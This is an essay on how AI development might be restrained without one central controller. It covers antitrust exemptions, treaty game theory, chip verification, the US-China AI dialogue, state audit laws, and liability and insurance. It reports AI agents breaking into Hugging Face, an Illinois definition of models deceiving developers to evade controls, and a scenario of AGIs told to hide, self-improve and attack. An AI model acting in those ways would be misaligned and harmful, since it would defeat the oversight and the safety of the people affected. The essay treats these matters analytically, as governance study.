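If each company could slow down by itself, none of them would need an antitrust exemption. David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. In a 13 September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and so needed nobody's permission. He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, since they would face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But he also wrote that if they wanted to avoid building superintelligence, the simplest course was to "agree not to build it". If he meant that the two companies should agree with each other, he was suggesting something close to what the subscribers are suing over.

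Other opponents of an exemption want the safety work to continue without one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes giving safety talks a proper structure now, as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". This would be enough if the main danger were careless testing. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, and recommends certified test environments, fast incident reporting and full liability for negligence, none of which requires a company to get its rivals' consent.

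The opposing argument is that speed itself is dangerous and that no company can do much about it alone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that competition rewards whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the biologists who agreed on limits for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The Boeing example also counts against relying on regulation alone, since the company had a regulator.

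Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face attack show that companies can slow down alone for a few weeks. How much longer they could do it depends on their lead. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI were level and everyone else was four months behind. Either company would fall into second place as soon as it stopped alone, but if both stopped, they could wait four months before anyone caught up. So if Sacks is right that there are two leaders, they can easily slow down together, but either would find it hard to do alone.

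One company could stop first and hope that the other followed. That would be lawful without a deal between them, but saying "we will if you will" is legally risky. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war. The FTC could object whether or not the rival accepted.

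Even lawful talks could lead to costly lawsuits. The agencies can use a policy statement to tell companies when the government won't sue, but the statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can demand triple damages. The subscribers sued within a week of a public essay, which is some evidence for Amodei's claim that companies need legal protection before they discuss pacing seriously. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement.

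Amodei said in his first essay that regulating all American frontier companies would be "the most effective method of pacing". His second essay, of 30 November, concentrated on legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he didn't think obeying the new rules should protect a company from being sued for harm. His position on lawsuits answers Sacks's complaint that the companies wanted an approval process in place of product liability.

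A law can also benefit the industry it restricts. In 1969 the American cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress banned the advertisements instead. Some economists have since argued that the ban made the companies more profitable, because they no longer had to match one another's spending. The ban may have both protected public health and helped the existing brands, and an agreement among AI companies to slow down could likewise serve both safety and the companies' own interests.

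### Who would be inside, and who would be left out?

The obvious members of a pacing agreement are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They aren't fully independent, since Google's parent company owns part of Anthropic. Chinese developers would not be part of it at first. If the four companies restrained only themselves, they wouldn't control AI centrally, because they couldn't decide what anyone else built.

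A purely voluntary pact would help outsiders. If the members develop AI at half their usual speed, a newcomer eight months behind that continues at full speed closes half a month of the gap every month and catches up after 16 months. In general, the members' lead lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months, where *L* is the initial lead in months and *s* is the members' speed as a fraction of the outsider's. Knowing this, the members would want the government to bind the outsiders too. Il Foglio sees this as the classic way to raise rivals' costs, because a limit that Anthropic accepts becomes an advantage only when the state imposes it on everybody.

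The effect on newcomers depends on whether the limit caps AI capability or its growth rate. For example, a leader's AI might score 100 on some capability scale and a newcomer's 50. If the law allows nobody to go above 120, the newcomer can draw level, which would spread power more evenly. If the law instead lets everyone grow by 20 per cent a year, and both do, after five years the leader is at about 249 and the newcomer at 124. The newcomer cannot catch up as long as the leader grows at the full rate, so this limit would freeze the ranking.

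Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces his announcement of the second essay, which mentions "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves AI). Such a limit might bind the leaders most, since their AI is best at research, and newcomers could still catch up by copying or buying more chips. But the fixed cost of the accompanying audits would weigh most on small companies, as Sacks argued. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that such rules would strangle young companies and possibly open models. That seems likely if the rules cover every developer, and less likely if they apply only at the frontier.

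Whoever wrote and applied the safety tests would also have power over newcomers. A standard can keep out a competitor even if most of the people who wrote it were honest. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a safety device for boilers. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, and in 1971 he helped produce a letter that his company used to tell customers Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

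Critics already doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative says that METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Neither connection shows that the evaluators are biased, but a new AI company that failed their tests would have good reason to want to appeal to somebody else.

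If the companies did get a waiver, officials would decide which talks it covered. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and selectively allowing their release, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. A waiver that officials could withdraw at will would give them more leverage over the same companies, and a developer that had angered the president might not get one. Congress could reduce that danger by writing the conditions into law, so that any developer that met them could join, and by requiring the companies to publish what they agreed to.

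## Can states hold each other to AI limits without a world authority?

An antitrust waiver could let American companies slow down together, but it would not bind developers in China, so the last of Amodei's three steps was an agreement between governments. No court could force the United States and China to comply, so they would have to hold each other to the agreement.

The payoffs for Alpha and Beta can apply to the two countries. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0.

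### Getting caught and meeting again

The gain from rushing is 1, so a penalty that is certain to follow deters rushing if it is worth more than 1. If inspectors catch a rushing country only with probability *p*, and other countries then impose a penalty worth *F*, the country loses *pF* on average, so care is the better choice when *pF* is greater than 1.

| Chance of catching a rusher | Penalty must be greater than |
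|---|---|
| **90%** | 1.1 |
| **50%** | 2 |
| **10%** | 10 |
| **1%** | 100 |

If inspectors catch only one cheater in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the gain from cheating, and only a very powerful body could impose that. Good inspection therefore reduces the need for a central controller. False accusations also raise the penalty needed. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p* and wrongly accuse a careful country with probability *f*, the condition is (*p* − *f*) × *F* > 1, where *F* is the penalty as a multiple of the gain from cheating. If they catch half of all cheaters but also accuse three in ten careful countries, the penalty has to exceed five times the gain, compared with twice the gain if they make no false accusations.

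Two countries that expect to deal with each other for years may need no outside enforcer. Each can be careful until the other rushes, then rush in every later round. Compared with staying careful, a country that rushes first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. Whether rushing first is worthwhile depends on δ, the value of the next round as a share of this one. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − δ) and rushing first is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so staying careful is at least as good when δ is one third or more.

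Most governments value next year more than a third as much as this one, so they should easily meet the condition if cheating is discovered within a year. Secret cheating makes it harder to meet. If the rival finds out only after *k* rounds, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/3. A government that values each year at 80 per cent of the year before would keep its word if cheating were discovered within four years, but not if it took five.

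All of this assumes that the betrayed country can still retaliate. Let *w* be the chance that a single act of cheating wins permanently, so that the winner collects 4 in every later round. Care then holds only if δ(1 − *w*) is at least one third. If *w* is one half, δ must be at least two thirds, and if *w* is above two thirds, no δ is high enough. If a permanent win were worth 10 a round instead of 4, even a country that valued the future almost as highly as the present would cheat when *w* was above about 22 per cent.

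The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes this situation. Its author expects the first AGIs to follow human orders and then to spread to more and more owners. Any owner could tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack, and the first to do so would probably win, so the owners face a one-time prisoner's dilemma. The author grants that the world has survived a fairly similar nuclear standoff, though with only nine nuclear powers. One remedy the author considers is universal surveillance by a coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs and the people who direct them, which would make that coalition a central controller.

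The essay's argument is strongest if an AGI can grow powerful in secret. If it needs a huge data centre, rivals may notice in time to respond, and states are again playing a repeated game.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The economist Scott Barrett studies how treaties can hold when nobody can force a country to join or stay. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the models in his 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treaties attracted many members mainly when there was little to gain from cooperating. When there was a lot to gain, most countries did better to stay out and benefit from the others' efforts, because members had no punishment they would want to carry out.

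The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, addressed this problem with trade measures. Members stopped buying CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Every country in the United Nations had joined by 2009. Barrett argues that the threat of trade restrictions was believable because members gained from carrying it out. Without the restrictions, production could have moved to countries with no limits, and the members' own companies would have lost business with no benefit to the ozone layer.

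Trade measures also make joining more attractive as membership grows. Suppose joining costs a country 2 points, and staying out costs it half a point of trade for every member. No country wants to join first, but once five have joined, every other country is better off joining too. To avoid a stalled start, the negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

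Governments had advantages with ozone that they lack with AI. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts in CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. Companies could make substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI. A country could earn some money by secretly making CFCs, but could not use them to dominate its neighbours.

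Cheating also left evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. AI limits could not be checked this way, because air sampling cannot detect a training run.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. In 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment in which groups of ten people had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Not knowing how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when people didn't know how much the group had to contribute, because nobody could tell that their own contribution would be decisive. Governments don't know how capable an AI has to be before people lose control of it, so they are closer to the groups that didn't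 know how much was needed.

States do have one advantage in enforcing AI limits, because a few companies in a few countries make advanced chips and the machines that print them. Those countries could sell only to governments that accepted limits and inspections, much as the ozone treaty's members restricted trade with outsiders. Current American policy has a different aim. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls a few days before. China has no published way to get the chips by accepting safety limits, so the controls give it no reason to accept any.

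The members of the Montreal Protocol enforce it themselves, and its secretariat is a small office. A two-thirds vote can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and it binds even members who voted against. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each country must ratify, so the members' power has stayed narrow. Members of a chip club, however, could decide who builds advanced AI anywhere, and the club would be a central controller if it acted as one body.

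### Counting chips and checking what they do

Inspectors would have no air samples to test, so they would have to begin with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, usually in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and are visible to satellites. Smaller or rented collections of chips are harder to track. Before the new restrictions, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that renting data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A count of legally imported chips inside China could have missed around 40 per cent of that computing power, though inspectors could count the rented chips if the host countries reported who was using them.

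Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors would use the developer's training records to rerun small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the snapshots. They would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a country used 1 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. The check would miss any chips the country hadn't declared.

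Another approach is to build the limits into the hardware. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues published a set of reports on what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their design would put a small security processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed case. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on how many chips may train one model together, and block anything that broke them. Opening the case would disable the chip. Governments could later load new rules without replacing the hardware. China would not have to show American inspectors its data, because its own chips would enforce the limit.

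| Tool | What exists | What is only proposed | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips** | Export licences and satellite images of large sites | An international register of owners | A government looking for targets or critics |
| **Locating chips** | Optional Nvidia software, announced in December 2025 | Compulsory location checks | The chipmaker's own government |
| **Inspecting data centres** | Companies' own records and some private audits | Foreign inspectors who rerun samples of training | Spies working as inspectors |
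| **Hardware that limits itself** | Chips that can prove which software they are running | Sealed processors that enforce treaty rules | Whoever can change the rules |

The hardware is the most ambitious of these tools and the furthest from use. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected systems based on Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machines, which a government hosting the chips would have for years. Petrie and colleagues' sealed case is meant to prevent such attacks, but engineers would have to show that it could withstand a determined state.

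Trust is a problem too. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips had a hidden feature for tracking them or switching them off, which Nvidia denied. American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of a limit built into a Chinese chip. Both governments could examine a published design, but each would still have to check that the factory had followed it.

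If five governments each held a key to the rules and a change required all five keys, any one government could block an urgent limit. If one key were enough, any one government could switch off everyone's AI. Requiring three keys would avoid both extremes, but any three governments that agreed could then decide who trained advanced models. Those three would be a central controller, and they would need hardly any police to enforce their decisions.

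### The threat of sabotage

Governments could also enforce limits without inspectors by threatening to wreck a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they expect any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence to face sabotage from rivals who fear for their survival. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the leading powers are already in it. A rival could start by spying, then secretly disrupt training runs, and as a last resort bomb data centres. To make the standoff more stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would respond and build data centres far from cities.

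In the terms used above, a state can supply *F* itself by sabotaging a rival's project, but it is unclear whether it would. In an invented example, domination by the rival is a loss of 100 and a major war is a loss of 200. A missile strike works half the time and carries a 10 per cent risk of war, which is an expected loss of 20. If *q* is the chance that the rival's project would end in domination, the strike reduces the expected loss from domination by 50*q*, so it is worthwhile only when *q* is above 40 per cent. A secret cyberattack with the same chance of success and a 1 per cent risk of war is worthwhile when *q* is above 4 per cent.

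The mild threats are therefore the believable ones, but a developer can defend against them. If better security cut the cyberattack's chance of success to one in ten, *q* would have to reach 20 per cent before the attack made sense. A government that waited for the danger to become that clear might find that its rival already had a decisive lead.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur would strike first, against a country that had attacked nobody. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments could not observe a rival's progress well enough, so they might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Attacking a harmless project is the false accusation *f* from the earlier condition, and here the wrongly accused country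 might have nuclear weapons.

The closest precedent is the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed its enrichment sites. These cases show that governments do sabotage technology they fear, but they are weak evidence about what the United States and China would dare to do to each other, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

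Mutual sabotage appeals to pluralists because neither side has to obey the other. That would change if one country learned to disable every rival's data centres while protecting its own. It would then be the central controller by force, as in Yudkowsky's example of burning the GPUs. Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, has since written that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, in an essay of 22 November 2026 quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Deterrence between states wouldn't solve that problem, except by delaying such systems.

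### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would create a communication channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither passage contains a commitment to limit what a country may build.

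Bessent described a slightly larger agenda in a later speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be the start of a common standard. But officials had not said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

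An alert channel cannot punish anybody, so it adds nothing to *F*, but it might prevent an accidental war. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have trouble telling an accident from an attack, and a prompt call from Washington could help. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so the warning would be more useful if China could check it.

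Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Xi's words, as Xinhua reported them, were more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

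The difference matters because "involved" could mean very little. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each. The report also notes that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of operation, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored. Although a navy can count a rival's submarines, it can't see from outside whether a person or a program gave the order to fire.

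The governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published any results by the end of the month. Three days before the planned date, a commentary in China's Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be easier to check than a promise about military command, since many people outside government use the released models and could test them.

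The dialogue takes place within the trade negotiations, which both helps and endangers it. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, so each has future meetings to lose by cheating, as repeated play requires. Soybeans and aircraft orders add to the stakes. But a quarrel about something else could end the talks. China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions, although on 24 November it extended its pause on mineral export curbs. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

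There is no sign that these talks will produce a world authority. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The arrangement could still give each government more power over its own AI developers, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American company hasn't reported. For the channel to work, both governments would need their developers to report serious incidents quickly, and a way to find out when they hadn't.

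## Can laws, auditors and insurers restrain AI companies without one controller?

A government that promises to warn a rival about AI accidents needs some control over its own developers, but it may not need to take charge of them all. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who compete for a shared resource have often restrained one another without one authority in charge of them all.

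Ostrom collected cases, some lasting centuries, in which people sustained a shared pasture or fishery without state control or a private owner. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such a resource without one or the other. She also described failures, so she wasn't claiming that people never need a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful ruler.

Elinor Ostrom pointed out that the usual case for a Leviathan, a central ruler who enforces the rules, assumes the ruler knows who cheated. If the ruler often fines honest herders by mistake, herders may still do better by overgrazing, because following the rules doesn't reliably spare them a fine. False accusations weaken the penalties in an AI treaty for the same reason.

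### Rivals who shared a basin

One of Ostrom's cases is a race between large organizations, the cities and water companies around Pasadena, California, that pumped from the same underground basin. By the late 1930s they were taking about 29,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is roughly 1,230 cubic metres), a third more than the 21,900 they could take without draining the basin. A city that cut back alone would have left its water to its neighbours and might have weakened its legal claim, because pumping helped to establish a right to the water.

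In 1937 Pasadena sued about thirty other groundwater pumpers. The court had a state agency study the basin, and once everyone had the same figures, all but one of the pumpers settled. They agreed to cut back in the same proportion, so a city that had been pumping 3,000 acre-feet would have kept about 2,230. A "watermaster" then measured what everyone took. The one company that refused to settle appealed, and in 1949 California's supreme court held it to the same terms.

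Nobody ran the basin, but the pumpers needed a state agency to supply facts they all trusted and a court that could bind the company that refused. Ostrom called such arrangements polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities make rules and none is supreme. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) recommends it for AI, describing it as "many legitimate centers of oversight rather than one institutional or moral chokepoint".

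Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements had in common. Frontier developers meet some of them.

| Ostrom's principle | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Everyone knows who may use the resource** | Partly, because few companies train the largest models but newcomers keep arriving |
| **Rules suit local conditions** | Partly, because limits on computing power go out of date as training improves |
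| **People whom the rules affect can help change them** | The companies can, but most of the public cannot |
| **Monitors answer to the users** | Partly, through auditors whom the companies hire |
| **Penalties start small and grow** | Yes in Illinois, although they stay small |
| **Disputes are quick and cheap to settle** | No |
| **The government lets users organize** | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
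| **Larger systems have several layers of rules** | Yes within the United States and Europe, but not worldwide |

The table makes the AI industry look better than it should, because Ostrom deliberately excluded cases in which users could do major harm to outsiders and cases in which a group could form a cartel and move the market price. The Pasadena pumpers were mainly threatening their own water supply, while an AI accident could hurt millions of people who had no part in any agreement among the companies. So her findings are a poor argument for letting AI companies govern themselves and a better one for giving several outside bodies some power over them.

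Any system for restraining AI companies without one controller raises three questions: whether it binds every competitor, whether the largest companies can capture it, and whether it can stop a company in an emergency.

### What the states have enacted

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July, is the first law in the United States to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it will find and handle catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has followed the law. A catastrophic risk means a real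 danger that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The largest fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the smallest company in this group, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest first fine. The fine alone won't change a decision about a model worth billions. Publicity might do more, because the company must publish the auditor's report, with some parts removed, and anyone who later sued the company could use it.

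A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework. Because the company decides which thresholds count as dangerous, it can reduce the risk of a fine by keeping its promises vague. The auditor checks only whether the company followed its own rules and doesn't assess whether the model is safe.

In an emergency, Illinois would depend on the developer to report what happened. A developer has 72 hours after learning of a critical safety incident to tell the state, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, limits such incidents to those involving death, injury or a realized catastrophe, and those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging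 Face without physically hurting anyone, so lawyers could argue about whether a developer would have to report a similar attack. After receiving a report, the state can pass it to other officials and seek a fine, but nothing in the law as Latham & Watkins describe it lets officials halt a model.

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Hiring one is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). LegiPlex's *California Senate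 Bill SB813* describes an earlier version under which certification might have protected developers from liability. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final wording weakens both incentives.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Dropping that ban makes it easier for companies to capture their auditors, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company soon afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

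### Who should choose the auditor?

Illinois forbids auditors and the developers they audit to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please the developer.

There is good evidence that auditors report more accurately when they are independent of the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for one air pollutant, but independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some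 of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

Smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI, so a false pass would be harder to catch in an AI audit. Still, Illinois could copy the experiment cheaply without giving anyone the power to decide who builds AI. It could assign auditors at random from a list such as California's and charge developers for them through the fee they already pay the state.

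### Powers in Brussels

The European Union comes closest to being able to stop a company. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide revenue (about eleven days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

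These powers cover any provider that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but the Act still binds it. The Commission is harder for American companies to capture than a state legislature, although they can ask Washington for help. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies.

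However, the Act largely exempts research before a model goes on the market. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't stop a laboratory in California from using that model to build the next one. If an intelligence explosion began inside a company, it might be over before the company put any of the resulting models on the market.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to find dangers itself, because it must pay for the harm it causes. Nobody has to write a rule for every danger in advance.

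The incentive fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which reduces the world's expected damages by $1 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than $50 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected damages by only $50 million, and the company has no financial reason to take it.

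Companies may also persuade legislators to limit their liability. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), Illinois bill SB 3444 would have protected developers from claims over catastrophic harm, including harm caused by carelessness, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, partly because Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. SB 315 creates no new right for victims to sue, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged.

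Compulsory insurance could help with both problems, since an insurer that expects to pay claims will check the risks first. The nuclear industry is the most useful precedent. American reactor owners must carry private insurance, and after a very costly accident at any plant, every owner pays into a common fund, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their insurer took the institute's ratings into account.

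Joseph Rees tells the institute's story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute raised standards across the industry, but its inspectors criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the company's board, and its top managers left. Much of the daily oversight came from peer pressure and insurance, but these were backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

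AI has no such arrangement. Insurers have little accident history to base prices on, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large ones had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. A law requiring AI developers to insure themselves might leave them unable to buy a policy, which would amount to a ban that nobody had voted for. The government could avoid this by offering the insurance itself, but it would then have the power to refuse developers coverage.

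### Evaluators on the premises

An annual auditor can miss what happens between visits, so Amodei's pacing proposal began with outside evaluators working inside the companies. They could watch models the public never sees, like those running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Governments have placed inspectors inside companies in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant and has limited how long they may stay, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The New York Federal Reserve kept examiners inside large banks, and a review it commissioned in 2009 from the finance professor David Beim found that they deferred too much to the bankers. Evaluators at an AI company would face the same temptation, and if the company hosted them voluntarily, it could send them home. They could raise an alarm in an emergency but would have to rely on others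 to act on it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes part of this idea. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

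Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and an outside auditor or evaluator independently checks the same thing. An independent committee of the board then receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed. The companies have no common auditor or agreed method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

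The courts could still give the accord some force. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If a developer without an outside auditor caused an accident, the victims' lawyers could point to the six companies that had promised to hire one. But then six large companies would have written the standard for smaller rivals that never signed. Smaller laboratories already had complaints of this kind in August, when leading companies met officials at the White House about rules for frontier models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

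### Spreading ownership instead of authority

Bostrom, whose earlier work described the singleton, suggests sharing power in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) by having companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, while their home governments regulate safety. He thinks this is more practical than a national or international AGI project, especially if AGI comes soon, because companies, shares and courts already exist. A Brazilian pension fund could own part of an American developer without Brazil having to negotiate a treaty.

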